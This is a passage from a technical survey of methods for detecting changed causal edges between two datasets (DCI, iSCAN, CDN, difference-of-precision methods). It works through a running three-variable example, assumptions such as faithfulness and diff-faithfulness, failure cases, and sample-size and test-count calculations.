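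Squaring also makes small effects hard to detect. With 200 observations per dataset, the estimate of the change in A's diagonal entry from inverting the two sample covariance matrices has a standard error of about 0.24, and the true change in variant 1 is only 0.16. The off-diagonal entry for A and C is much easier to detect, because it changes by 0.4 with a standard error of 0.13. But if the program wrongly treats A's diagonal entry as unchanged, it removes all three variables in one round and finds no edges.

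The published comparison with DCI does not test this weakness, because Ghoshal and Honorio simulated pairs of graphs in which every non-zero entry of Δ was at least 0.25 in absolute value, which would have excluded Variant 1. With 1,000 observations and 10 repetitions per graph size, their method had average F1 scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.86 for 5, 10 and 15 variables, against 0.65, 0.41 and 0.84 for DCI. The methods were nearly equal with 15 variables, and nothing in the theory explains why DCI should do worst with 10 variables and best with 15, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

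Errors can also build up from one removal to the next. *BUILD with Precision* (2025) describes this problem for an algorithm that recovers a single causal graph by removing variables from its precision matrix, and addresses it by periodically re-estimating the matrix. Ghoshal and Honorio's method already re-estimates Δ after each round, which should limit the buildup but cannot restore a variable removed too early.

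### Unequal and changing noise variances

The noise variances may differ between variables as long as each one is the same in both datasets. Suppose A, B and C have noise variances 1, 2 and 4 in both datasets of variant 1. A's diagonal entry then rises from 1.32 to 1.36, and B's and C's still don't change. The four steps find A → C as before, although with Gaussian noise the full graph behind either dataset could not be learned from the data.

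Malik and colleagues develop this into a general result. They also re-estimate the precision difference step by step, and allow Gaussian or non-Gaussian noise with unequal variances. The shape of the noise distribution matters little because precision matrices depend only on variances and covariances. Their conditions for recovering the whole difference graph concern its layering, which divides the variables into levels so that every arrow runs from an earlier level to a later one. The rounds of removal in step 2 produce such levels. They report that simulations support the theory and that the algorithm scales well.

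A noise variance that differs between the datasets causes more trouble, because it changes diagonal entries even when no edge has changed. Ghoshal and colleagues handle this by stopping step 2 when no zero diagonal entry remains. They leave the edges among the remaining variables undirected and claim that the skeleton is still correct.

This claim can hold only under conditions that exclude the noise-only case from the first section. When the variance of C's noise rises from 1 to 2, the diagonal entries of the precision matrix fall from 1.25 to 1.125 for B and from 1 to 0.5 for C, and the entry for B and C changes from −0.5 to −0.25. Step 1 drops A, and step 2 then finds no zero on the diagonal. No other variables remain for step 4 to leave out, so the program keeps an undirected line B – C although no weight has changed. An analyst can catch the error by applying DCI's regression test to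 each undirected line, since the coefficient of B in the regression of C is 0.5 in both datasets.

### Finding shifted variables in nonlinear models

iSCAN, the method of Chen and colleagues, extends the idea of removing variables one by one to nonlinear additive noise models, in which each variable is a nonlinear function of its parents plus independent noise. Instead of a precision matrix, it uses the score function, which is unrelated to scores such as BIC. If p(x) is the probability density of the data, the score function is the gradient of its logarithm,

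$$s(x) = \nabla \log p(x).$$

Its Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of s, with entry $\partial s_j/\partial x_k$ in row j and column k. For linear Gaussian data with all means zero, s(x) = −Θx, so the Jacobian is −Θ at every data point. In a nonlinear model, its entries vary from point to point.

This variation identifies the leaves, the variables that affect no others. Take two variables with A = noise and B = A² + noise, where both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. The diagonal entries are

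$$\frac{\partial s_B}{\partial B} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial s_A}{\partial A} = -1 - 4A^2 + 2(B - A^2).$$

B is a leaf, and its diagonal entry is constant. A's diagonal entry varies because A also appears in the equation for B. Under the assumptions below, a variable is a leaf exactly when its diagonal entry has zero variance across the data.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem concerns the pooled data from both datasets. Suppose C is a leaf in both datasets and its noise has variance 1 in both. Let m₁ and m₂ be the values that C's equations in the two datasets predict from its parents, and let π be the probability that a pooled observation came from dataset 1, given the values of all the variables. The diagonal entry for C in the pooled data is then

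$$\frac{\partial s_C}{\partial C} = -1 + \pi(1-\pi)(m_1 - m_2)^2.$$

If the mechanism of C is the same in both datasets, m₁ equals m₂ and the entry is constant. If the mechanism shifted, the entry varies, because π changes from point to point and the two predictions usually do too. The entry also varies if C's noise variance changed. So iSCAN finds a variable that is a leaf in each dataset, checks whether its entry varies in the pooled data, removes the variable and repeats. Reversing the order of removal gives a causal order.

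The pooled test is only valid for leaves, since any other variable's diagonal entry varies in the pooled data even without a shift. iSCAN therefore needs nonlinear effects to tell leaves from other variables. In linear Gaussian data, every diagonal entry is constant within a dataset, so every variable looks like a leaf. With perfect estimates from variant 3, iSCAN would flag B as well as C, although only C's mechanism changed.

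Chen and colleagues assume that every effect is nonlinear and that each noise term's log density has a constant, non-zero second derivative. This limits the noise to Gaussian distributions, though the variance may change. They also assume causal sufficiency and, like Bystrova and Devijver, one underlying model from which an intervention may delete arrows. But they don't need faithfulness or sparse graphs, and the analyst doesn't have to know which dataset is the baseline.

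With finite data, no estimated variance is exactly zero. iSCAN therefore divides the variance of a leaf's entry in the pooled data by the smaller of its variances in the two separate datasets, and flags the variable if the ratio exceeds a threshold (2 in the experiments). The analyst can instead sort the ratios and look for a sharp drop. Computing time grows linearly with the number of variables but with the cube of the number of pooled observations, so doubling the observations multiplies the time by eight.

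### From shifted variables to edges

To find the changed edges, iSCAN estimates the parents of each shifted variable separately in each dataset and reports the edges from parents found in only one dataset. It selects the parents from the variables earlier in the order using FOCI (feature ordering by conditional independence). FOCI repeatedly adds the variable that most improves the prediction of the shifted variable, given those already chosen, and stops when no remaining variable improves it.

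This approach still estimates parents separately in each dataset, but only for the shifted variables. If 5 of 100 variables shifted, the analyst compares 5 pairs of parent sets instead of two whole graphs, which leaves far fewer chances for a false difference. But if FOCI finds a parent in one dataset and misses it in the other, the edge still appears to have changed.

Chen and colleagues tested iSCAN's first stage on simulated graphs with 10 to 50 variables and 500 observations per dataset. They shifted 20% of the variables by deleting up to three arrows into each. Over 30 simulations per setting, iSCAN had a higher F1 score for finding the shifted variables than all six competing methods, including DCI and UT-IGSP. This held for Gaussian noise and for two non-Gaussian types that violate the theory's assumptions. Its lead over several competitors, including DCI, was clearest in graphs with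 hubs.

But the shifts in these simulations were very large. The unchanged effects had the form sin(X²), while the deleted ones had the form 4cos(2X² − 3X). If the parent has a standard normal distribution, a deleted effect adds a variance of about 6 to its child, and an unchanged effect adds about 0.2. Comparing each variable's variance between the datasets might therefore have found many of the shifted variables, but Chen and colleagues did not include that baseline. DCI was also at a disadvantage because it assumes linear effects.

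They then applied both stages to ovarian cancer data that DCI had analysed. The resulting difference graph had two hub genes, BIRC3 and PRKAR2B. DCI had identified both, and an earlier undirected method had identified BIRC3. The agreement shows that the finding doesn't depend on one choice of model, but it isn't an independent replication because all three analyses used the same data.

### Training a network to recognise the changed variables

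The methods so far derive a test from assumptions about the equations. Wu, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying biological perturbation targets through causal differential networks*, instead train a neural network on many pairs of datasets with known targets, which are the variables whose mechanisms an intervention changed directly. Their method, CDN, takes data from before and after an intervention and gives each variable a probability of being a target, but it doesn't report which edges changed.

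Wu and colleagues designed CDN for gene experiments with up to thousands of variables and sometimes only tens of cells after the intervention. The measurements are also very noisy. In one case they cite, a laboratory ran the same perturbations twice in the same type of cell, and the median correlation between the resulting changes in gene levels was only 0.16.

CDN first infers a rough causal graph for each dataset. It computes all pairwise correlations and runs FCI, a relative of PC that allows for unmeasured common causes, on 100 small subsets of five variables each. A neural network combines these results into a prediction for every pair of variables: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. A second network receives the difference between the first network's internal representations of the two graphs, together with each variable's mean and variance, and predicts the targets.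 (A variant for smaller problems passes on both representations instead of their difference.)

Wu and colleagues train both networks together, so the first network's graphs only need to be good enough to reveal the targets. An edge that the first network misses in both datasets does little harm, as in plain subtraction. The second network can also learn to ignore differences that tend to be noise, which subtraction can't do.

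For training, they generated 8,640 simulated datasets with known graphs and targets. They then continued training on real experiments, for which they knew the targets but not the graphs. The first stage took about 6 hours and the second about 1 hour on one graphics processor.

The main test used five datasets from Perturb-seq, a technique that alters the activity of chosen genes and measures gene levels in single cells. For each perturbation, CDN ranked up to 1,000 candidate genes, and Wu and colleagues concentrated on cases where the target was not the gene whose level changed most. A rank of 1 means the true target came first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The table shows three of the five datasets. CDN's training data included nothing from the tested cell line.

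| Method | K562, genome-wide | K562, essential genes | Jurkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDN, trained on simulated and real data | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CDN, trained on simulated data only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Differential expression test | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| PDGrapher, a neural network that uses a database of protein interactions | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The differential expression test ranks genes by how clearly their levels changed and uses no causal graph. CDN beat it on all three datasets when trained on both simulated data and real perturbations, but did worse on two of them when trained only on simulated data. So most of CDN's advantage on these datasets comes from training on real perturbations with known targets. CDN may have learned what this kind of genetic perturbation typically looks like, which would help less with a disease or a different kind of intervention. Even a rank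 of 0.97 puts the true target about 30th among 1,000 candidates, which is useful for choosing follow-up experiments but doesn't identify the cause.

The results for drugs support this caution. Wu and colleagues tested CDN on six combinations of drug and cell line without further training on drug data, and it placed the true target among the top 100 candidates in three. The true target's average rank over the six was 0.55, close to chance and to the 0.51 from the differential expression test. One drug's target ranked 0.93 in one cell line and 0.01 in the other. Drugs often act on proteins without changing the activity of the genes that encode them, so these data may not contain the information needed to identify the target.

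### What training on simulated pairs assumes

A trained network makes no explicit assumptions, but it can only learn from the kinds of change in its training data. Wu and colleagues simulated hard interventions, which remove the influence of all of a variable's parents, and soft ones, which add a constant to its equation or multiply the parents' whole contribution by a constant. Variant 3 is a change of the last kind, because B's contribution to C is multiplied by 1.8. Variant 1 is none of these, because C gains a new parent while the effect of B stays the same. CDN might still recognise such a change, even though the simulations don't include any like it.

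The simulated graphs also have no feedback loops, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are common in biology. They also acknowledge that methods trained this way tend to assume causal sufficiency, which is unrealistic for biological data. They prove that some setting of the second network's weights would give the right targets from correct graphs and summary statistics, but they don't prove that training finds it.

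CDN showed some ability to generalise in their tests on simulated data. With 20 variables, linear effects and one hard intervention, it had a mean average precision of 0.82 (1 would mean it always ranked the true targets first), compared with 0.58 for DCI and 0.10 for UT-IGSP. With polynomial effects and multiplied mechanisms, neither of which appeared in training for this test, CDN scored 0.97, but a simpler method that treats the dataset label as a variable did equally well. Each setting had only five random graphs. DCI was also not designed for this task, so Wu and colleagues used its edges to rank variables by each variable's share of changed edges. If an edge counts towards the share of both variables it connects, B and C would tie in variant 3.

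### Comparing the methods

| Method | Model class | Noise assumption | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoshal and Honorio | Linear | Any shape; each variable's variance is the same in both datasets | Directed changed edges, including changed weights | Repeated estimates of the precision difference; exponential in the worst case |
| Malik and colleagues | Linear | Gaussian or non-Gaussian; variances may differ between variables | Directed changed edges, under conditions on the layering | Repeated estimates of the precision difference; efficient according to its developers |
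| iSCAN | Nonlinear functions plus noise | Gaussian; variances may change | Shifted variables, then directed edges that exist in only one dataset | Proportional to the number of variables and the cube of the number of pooled observations |
| CDN | Whatever the training data contain | Whatever the training data contain | A probability for each variable; no changed edges | About 7 hours of training, then seconds per comparison in small simulations |

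## Judging whether real changes could cancel out

PC deletes a line when it finds a zero covariance, and DCI does so when it finds equal regression coefficients. But either can also arise when two effects happen to offset each other, which misleads PC in variant 2 of the running example and DCI in variant 4.

### A new effect that cancels an old one

In variant 2, A gains a direct effect of −0.4 on C. The path through B contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the two effects cancel and A and C are uncorrelated in dataset 2. PC therefore deletes the edge between A and C, the only one that changed, and records an empty separating set. It keeps the other two edges and, because B is not in the separating set, orients them as A → B ← C. The arrow from A to B happens to be right, but the one between B and C is reversed.

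Subtracting the skeletons then shows no change, because PC also returns A – B – C for dataset 1. Comparing the arrows is worse, because an analyst who knows that A comes before B would conclude that the arrow between B and C had reversed.

More data from dataset 2 would not help. Suppose C had no causes and a variance of 1.25, and B = 0.8A + 0.4C + noise of variance 0.8. This model has one arrow fewer than variant 2 but gives exactly the same Gaussian distribution, so BIC prefers it too.

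The coefficient tests do detect the change. The table gives the value in dataset 1, then the value in dataset 2. "Forward" again means that the later variable is the outcome.

| Variant and pair | Other variable in the regression | Forward coefficient | Backward coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, A – C | none | 0.40, 0 | 0.28, 0 |
| 2, A – C | B | 0, −0.40 | 0, −0.22 |
| 4, B – C | none | 0.50, 2.00 | 0.58, 0.43 |
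| 4, B – C | A | 0.50, 2.00 | 0.40, 0.40 |

All four coefficients for A – C change in variant 2, so DCI keeps the line. It deletes the other two lines and directs A → C, just as in variant 1.

Effects can cancel in systems that regulate themselves. A good thermostat, for example, makes the indoor temperature nearly independent of the outdoor temperature because the heating offsets the weather. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation has probability zero if the weights are drawn at random, is therefore not convincing for such systems.

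### A changed effect that looks constant in reverse

In variant 4, the effect of B on C rises from 0.5 to 2.0, but the coefficient of C in the regression of B on C and A is 0.40 in both datasets. Let w be the weight of B → C, v the variance of B given A, and σ² the noise variance of C. The coefficient is the covariance of B and C given A, divided by the variance of C given A:

$$\beta(w) = \frac{wv}{w^2v + \sigma^2}.$$

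It rises with w at first, peaks at w = σ/√v and then falls. When the effect is very strong, C is almost a copy of wB, so predicting B from C means dividing by w. Two different weights can therefore give the same coefficient. Setting β(w₁) = β(w₂) and cancelling the factor w₂ − w₁ leaves

$$w_1 w_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{v}.$$

In variant 4, both variances are 1, and 0.5 × 2.0 = 1. If the regression leaves out A, v is 1.64 and the product must be 0.61, so a change from 0.5 to 1.22 goes unnoticed instead. Each additional conditioning set can hide another value. DCI avoids the problem in variant 4 if it starts from the differing precision entries, because A is not a changed variable and so never enters a regression.

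That starting point can fail too. Suppose the coefficient of A → B rises from 0.8 in dataset 1 to 1.0 in dataset 2, where a new edge A → C also appears with coefficient 0.4. The precision entry for A and B in dataset 2 is then −1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.8, the same as in dataset 1, so the starting graph lacks the line A – B. Starting from the complete graph would not help, because the coefficient of A in the regression of B on A and C is 0.64 in both datasets.

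Approximate cancellation can also hide a change. With 200 observations per dataset and a 5% significance level, the backward test that includes A would have less than a 50% chance of detecting an increase from 0.5 to any value up to 3. The forward test would almost never miss an increase to 1.5. An analyst who knows which variable comes first should therefore run only the forward tests.

The simulations by Wang and colleagues could not reveal this weakness, because every changed edge had a weight of zero in one of the datasets, which makes the product zero.

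### Comparing the assumptions

Each method assumes that no cancellations occur that would make its output wrong. Wang and colleagues state this in their Assumptions 4.1 and 4.2. Bystrova and Devijver call their assumption diff-faithfulness. In August 2026, Ruer and colleagues replaced diff-faithfulness with two weaker conditions for their time-series versions of DCI and LDiffPC.

| Assumption | Needed for | What it requires | Variant 2 | Variant 4 |
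|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | PC, GES | A conditional independence holds only if the graph implies it | Fails | Holds |
| Assumption 4.1 | DCI's lines | For a changed edge, the coefficient differs in every regression, in both directions | Holds | Fails |
| Assumption 4.2 | DCI's arrowheads | A changed edge alters the effect's residual variance whenever the regression omits the cause, and the cause's whenever it includes the effect; a changed noise variance always alters the variable's residual variance | Holds | Holds |
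| Diff-faithfulness | LDiffPC | Coefficients are equal exactly when the other variables in the regression diff-separate the pair | Holds | Holds forward, fails backward |
| Diff-adjacency-faithfulness | Lines in the time-series versions | For a changed edge, the cause's coefficient differs in every regression of the effect | Holds | Holds |
| Diff-orientation-faithfulness | Arrowheads in time-series LDiffPC | If X – Z – Y are changed edges and X – Y is not, the coefficient for X and Y differs whenever the regression includes Z (if Z is a collider) or omits it (if not) | Holds | Holds |

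Neither faithfulness nor DCI's pair of assumptions implies the other, as variants 2 and 4 show. Wang and colleagues also give examples of each holding without the other. In their example where faithfulness holds, a direct effect changes but the simple regression coefficient is 0.5 in both datasets. A similar cancellation would occur in the running example if dataset 2 had C = 0.2A + 0.25B + noise. The total effect of A on C would still be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so DCI would delete A – C.

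Diff-faithfulness excludes more cases than necessary. Ruer and colleagues give the example of a chain X → Y → Z → W whose first and last edge weights are swapped between the two datasets. The total effect of X on W stays the same although two edges on the path changed, which violates diff-faithfulness. But the only consequence is that the algorithm deletes X – W, which is correct because X has no direct effect on W. Their weaker conditions allow such cases.

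However, diff-adjacency-faithfulness as printed covers only the regression of the effect on the cause. Variant 4 satisfies it, but Ruer and colleagues' pseudocode for time-series DCI also deletes a line when the backward coefficients are equal, so it would still delete B – C. (Their version of Assumption 4.2 also mistakenly lets the regression include the cause, in which case no changed edge could satisfy the assumption unless the noise changed too. The table gives Wang and colleagues' version.) Two of their four algorithms also need ordinary faithfulness in the normal regime, because they take some edge directions from a PC run on data from that regime.

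Wang and colleagues conjecture that DCI's assumptions are milder than faithfulness in finite samples. They count the equations that would each cause a violation if true. In a fully connected three-variable graph where only one weight changes, there are 11 such equations for faithfulness. There are only 4 for DCI's assumptions, because DCI only has to consider two changed variables.

One of those four equations holds only if the weight did not change. A real change can satisfy the others if the two weights meet a product condition like the one for variant 4, or if the weight changes sign but keeps its size. Such a sign change is easy to imagine in practice. If the weight of B → C went from 0.5 to −0.5, C would have variance 1.41 in both datasets. If DCI tested C first, it would keep the line B – C but direct it backwards.

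The count supports the conjecture only when few variables changed and DCI starts from the differing precision entries. If DCI starts from the complete graph, the number of conditions grows exponentially with the total number of variables. Simulations by Ruer and colleagues offer some indirect support. When they changed weights in systems of three to nine time series, the DCI-based methods generally found the altered variable more reliably than testing coefficients on the union of two PC graphs, which relies on faithfulness in both regimes. But each setting had only ten datasets, and the simulations do not show whether cancellations caused the difference.

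### How common near-cancellations are

With limited data, a correlation close to zero does as much harm as one that is exactly zero. If the new effect in variant 2 were −0.3 instead of −0.4, A and C would have a correlation of 0.09 in dataset 2. With 200 observations, PC's first test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about three times in four, and PC would delete the edge. Regressing C on A and B would detect the same effect about nine times in ten, but PC has no way to identify this as the right regression.

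A distribution is λ-strong-faithful if every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero is larger than λ in absolute value. The guarantees for the PC algorithm in large graphs need this condition to hold with λ of roughly √(d ln p / n), up to a constant, where d is the largest number of neighbours, p the number of variables and n the number of observations. With 100 variables, 10 neighbours and 300 observations, this formula gives about 0.39, and few real systems would satisfy the condition at that value.

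*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) gives lower bounds on how often the margin is violated when the weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and every noise variance is 1. The next table shows these bounds for graphs of 10 variables.

| Graph, ignoring arrowheads | Edges | Violations at λ = 0.01 | Violations at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
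| Tree | 9 | at least 9% | at least 61% |
| Single ring | 10 | at least 37% | at least 99% |
| Two variables, each joined to the other eight | 16 | over 99% | over 99% |

In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so nothing can cancel and the violations come from weak edges. Each additional path between two variables creates new ways for effects to cancel. The bound for trees is reliable because each condition concerns a different weight. For the other two graphs, the proof treats the conditions as independent, although many share the same weights, so those percentages are only a rough guide. Violations still become more common as graphs get larger and denser. Uhler and colleagues find them surprisingly common even with 10 variables, an average of two neighbours each and λ = 0.01.

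PC tests only some of the pairs and conditioning sets, so it needs only a restricted version of the condition. But that version has the same lower bound for trees, and for rings the bound at λ = 0.01 falls only from 37% to 25%. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) studies a weaker alternative, k-triangle-faithfulness, which restricts near-cancellations only among three variables that are all directly linked. That condition would still exclude variant 2.

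Uhler and colleagues also point out that these difficulties disappear if the analyst knows the order of the variables. DCI needs a margin too, because it misses a change whenever one of its coefficients barely differs between the two datasets. Wang and colleagues count the conditions for such failures but don't calculate how often random weights come close to meeting them.

### Hidden common causes

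In the first section's example, a hidden variable affects B and C with weight 1 in dataset 2 only. The direct effects among A, B and C are the same in both datasets, but the two kinds of method each report a different change. PC finds all three lines in dataset 2, so subtraction shows A – C as new. DCI keeps B – C and deletes A – C, because the total effect of A on C is 0.4 in both datasets.

The residual variance of B given A rises from 1 to 2, and that of C given A and B rises from 1 to 1.5. If only the effect of B on C had changed, both would have stayed at 1. These increases are a reason to look for a hidden cause, but they do not prove there is one, because two separate changes in noise could produce the same pattern. The best check is to measure the likely candidates, such as patient age or laboratory batch, add them to both datasets and see whether the reported edge disappears.

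A hidden variable that acts the same way in both datasets does less harm. Suppose the weight of B → C rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the hidden variable affects B and C with weight 1 in both datasets. Regressing C on A and B then gives coefficients on B of 1.0 and 1.4. Both are 0.5 too high, so their difference is correct. Wang and colleagues extend their proofs to this case.

A hidden variable that acts the same way in both datasets can still lead DCI to report a false change. Suppose the hidden variable is the same as before, but the edge that changes is A → B, from 0.8 to 0.4. The coefficient of A then goes from −0.4 to −0.2 in the regression of C on A and B, and from 0.4 to 0.2 in the regression on A alone. The backward coefficients also change, so DCI reports A – C in addition to A – B, although A has no direct effect on C in either dataset. This happens because B is a common effect of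 A and the hidden variable, so adjusting for B links the two, and the strength of that link depends on the edge that changed.

The residual variances of B and C stay the same here, so they don't help detect the error. An experiment that holds B fixed and varies A would show that the reported edge is false. Bystrova and Devijver suggest extending LDiffPC to handle hidden variables, as FCI does, but leave this to future work.

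### Reversed arrows

Suppose the arrow between B and C is reversed in dataset 2, so that C has no causes and B = 0.8A + 0.5C + noise, with all noise variances at 1. This violates the assumption of a shared order. DCI correctly deletes A – B and keeps B – C, but it cannot direct B – C. It also keeps A – C, because A and C are correlated in dataset 1 and independent in dataset 2. The variance of A is the same in both datasets, so DCI directs this line as A → C, which is the only arrow in its output and is false.

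No test on Gaussian data can reveal the mistake, because a model with the order A, B, C fits dataset 2 equally well. In that model, A → C appears with a coefficient of −0.32, B → C falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the noise variances of B and C change to 1.25 and 0.8. A model with the reversed edge fits the same data with no change in noise.

In variant 2, by contrast, the shared order needs only one changed weight, while a reversal would also have to change the noise of both B and C. If changes tend to be few, the analyst can compare how many each explanation requires. A better check is to use timing or an experiment to find out whether C affects B in dataset 2.

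### Selection and measurement error

Datasets can also differ in which cases they include. Suppose both groups of patients follow the equations for dataset 1, but a hospital records a patient in dataset 2 only if the patient's symptom score is above average. The score is A + C + noise of variance 1, and neither dataset includes the score. Among the recorded patients, the coefficient of A in the regression of C on A and B is −0.23 instead of 0. DCI reports A – C as the only changed edge.

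If the analyst knows the admission rule and can recover the score for the patients in dataset 1, applying the rule to those patients removes the false change, because both datasets then have the same selection.

The mistakes that measurement error causes depend on how many variables it affects. Suppose only dataset 2 measures B with an added error of variance 1. In the regression of C on A and B, the coefficient of A becomes 0.20 instead of 0, and that of B becomes 0.25 instead of 0.50. An analyst who knows the causal order and compares only these coefficients would report two changes that did not happen. DCI would report none. Error in an outcome variable doesn't bias the coefficients in its regression, so the coefficient of C in the regression of B on C is 0.58 in both datasets.

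DCI loses this protection if the other variables are noisy too. With an error of variance 1 on A, B and C in dataset 2, every coefficient changes and DCI reports all three pairs. If almost every edge appears to have changed, the analyst should therefore check the instruments. They can estimate the error variance by measuring some samples twice. They can then add artificial noise of that variance to the cleaner dataset and repeat the comparison, and changes caused only by the error will vanish.

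The backward regressions thus protect against error in one variable but miss the real change in variant 4. When a forward coefficient changes and a backward one does not, the variances can help to distinguish a real change from error. In variant 4, B's variance stays at 1.64 and C's rises from 1.41 to 7.56. With error in B alone, B's variance rises from 1.64 to 2.64 and C's stays at 1.41.

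## Working out how much data the comparison needs

Hidden variables and exact cancellations cause errors in a comparison however large the datasets are. Even without them, a comparison can miss real changes or report false ones if it has too few observations. The number of observations needed depends mostly on the size of the change, and much less on the number of variables.

### One edge

In dataset 2 of variant 1, A affects C with weight 0.4. Their partial correlation given B (the correlation that remains after adjusting for B) is 0.30. Suppose PC tests this edge at the 5% level and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting it. For a partial correlation ρ after adjusting for |S| variables, the standard formula is

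$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{atanh}\rho}\right)^2 + |S| + 3.$$

The 1.96 is the cut-off for a 5% test, and the 0.84 is the margin above it that gives 80% power. The atanh function puts the correlation on a scale where its standard error hardly depends on how large the correlation is. The formula gives about 87 observations. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the partial correlation would be 0.078 and the analyst would need about 1,290 observations.

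To test whether the coefficient *differs* between the datasets, the analyst needs, in each dataset,

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{2\sigma^2}{v\,(b_1 - b_2)^2}.$$

Here b₁ and b₂ are the two coefficients, σ² is the noise variance of the effect, and v is the variance of the cause that remains after adjusting for the other regressors. In variant 1, σ² is 1, v is 0.61 and the coefficients are 0 and 0.4, so n is about 161.

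The formula has a factor of two because both coefficients are estimates. Each has variance σ²/(nv), and the variance of their difference is the sum of the two. Testing only whether the coefficient in dataset 2 is zero involves one such variance, so the formula without the 2 applies and gives 80 observations. (The correlation formula gives 87, mainly because of its small-sample correction.) The comparison needs 161 observations per dataset, or about four times as many in total as the single test. An analyst who used the F statistic as Wang and colleagues printed it would calculate 98 per dataset, and with that many the correct test would have only 59% power.

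The same change of 0.4 is easier to find in variant 3. The analyst can leave A out of the regression of C on B, and B has variance 1.64, so 60 observations per dataset are enough. Strongly correlated causes make a change harder to find. If the other regressors explained 90% of A's variance, v would be 0.1 and the analyst in variant 1 would need about 980 observations per dataset.

With unequal datasets, 2/n in the calculation becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so the smaller dataset dominates. For variant 1:

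| Observations in the smaller dataset | Observations needed in the larger one |
|---|---|
| 161 | 161 |
| 100 | about 410 |
| 88 | about 1,000 |
| 81 | about 12,000 |
| 80 or fewer | no number is enough |

Adding healthy controls can't make up for having only 60 patients. The best split makes each group's size proportional to its residual standard deviation, so a group with four times the residual variance of the other should have twice as many observations.

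These numbers apply only if the analyst knows which regression to run. DCI runs without that knowledge and keeps A – C only if all four of its tests reject equality. Taken separately, the four tests need 123, 161, 177 and 394 observations per dataset for 80% power. DCI therefore needs about 400 per dataset to find a change that an analyst who knew the order could find with 161.

### How many tests a search runs

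According to Wang and colleagues, the number of tests in PC grows as p^s, where p is the number of variables and s is the maximum number of neighbours a variable has. The number of tests in DCI grows as the number of candidate edges times 2^(number of changed variables − 1), because DCI may have to try every subset of the other changed variables for each candidate edge. Each subset requires two regressions, one in each direction.

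The table applies both formulas to 100 variables.

| Case | Most neighbours | Changed variables | Candidate edges | PC, per dataset | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse graphs, few changes | 3 | 10 | 12 | 1 million | 6,144 |
| Dense graphs, few changes | 20 | 10 | 12 | 10⁴⁰ | 6,144 |
| Sparse graphs, many changes | 3 | 40 | 60 | 1 million | 3.3 × 10¹³ |

The entry of 10⁴⁰ is a worst case. In the best case, a variable with 20 neighbours still requires 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10 million, tests, because PC has to try every subset of the other 19 neighbours before it can accept each edge. At a million tests per second, that takes ten seconds, but with 40 neighbours it would take eight months.

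DCI becomes impractical at a similar number of *changed* variables. With 30 changed variables and 45 candidate edges, it could take almost seven hours at the same speed, and with 40 changed variables and 60 candidate edges, it could take a year. Bystrova and Devijver's LDiffPC draws its conditioning sets from all the variables, so with 100 variables it would need 2⁹⁸ tests for every edge that really changed, which is too many to run.

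The number of tests in DCI can depend on how many neighbours the variables have, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. This is because the number of changed variables can itself depend on the neighbours. When the effect of i on j changes, so does the precision entry between i and every other cause of j, just as the entry for A and B changed in variant 1. Suppose j has 20 causes and the weight of one changes. All 20 causes and j then count as changed variables, there are 20 candidate edges, and DCI could need 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million, tests to find a single changed edge. Hubs that act on many variables are less of a problem, because a change in one of a hub's effects adds only the other causes of the affected variable to the set of changed variables.

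### Why the number of variables matters so little

More variables mean more chances for a false edge, so each test needs a stricter significance level. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of pairs. The table shows the number of observations per dataset required to detect the change in variant 1 with 80% power after this correction, assuming one test per pair.

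| Variables | Pairs | Observations per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| one planned comparison | 1 | 161 |
| 10 | 45 | 345 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 566 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 780 |

The number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, so each tenfold increase in variables adds a little over 200 observations. The size of the change matters far more, since a change of 0.1 instead of 0.4 multiplies every number in the last column by 16.

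Wang and colleagues compared 377 activated T cells, a type of immune cell, with 298 resting ones, using 60 genes. If a pair of genes resembled A and C in variant 1, a single planned test would have 80% power to detect a change in weight of 0.28. After correcting for all 1,770 pairs, the change would have to be 0.50 to be detected with the same power. A missing edge in their difference graph is therefore weak evidence that an effect stayed the same.

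### The proven bounds

Ghoshal and Honorio proved how the required sample grows for their method, which works from the difference between the two precision matrices. It recovers the whole difference graph with probability at least 1 − δ if the smaller dataset has

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(d^2\,\frac{\log(p/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

observations, where the symbol 𝒪 hides a constant factor. As before, p is the number of variables. The method computes the precision difference for several subsets of the variables, and d is the largest number of non-zero entries in any of these matrices. In variant 1, d is 5. The number ε sets the smallest detectable change, because every changed edge must alter the relevant partial correlations by at least 2ε. (The abstract of the 2019 version has d instead of d², but the result it proves has d².)

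The bound assumes Gaussian data, a causal order shared by both datasets, and no cancellations. If noise variances change between the datasets, Ghoshal and colleagues guarantee only that the skeleton and the reported edge directions are correct.

There is also an incoherence condition, which limits how strongly the variables may be correlated:

$$K \le \frac{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_1)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_2)}{2d}.$$

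Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, and K is the largest product of an entry from one covariance matrix and an entry from the other. As printed, K includes products of two variances, so no pair of datasets could satisfy the condition, because the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is never larger than any of its variances. The proof needs only the products that include at least one covariance between two different variables, so K is presumably meant to be the largest of those.

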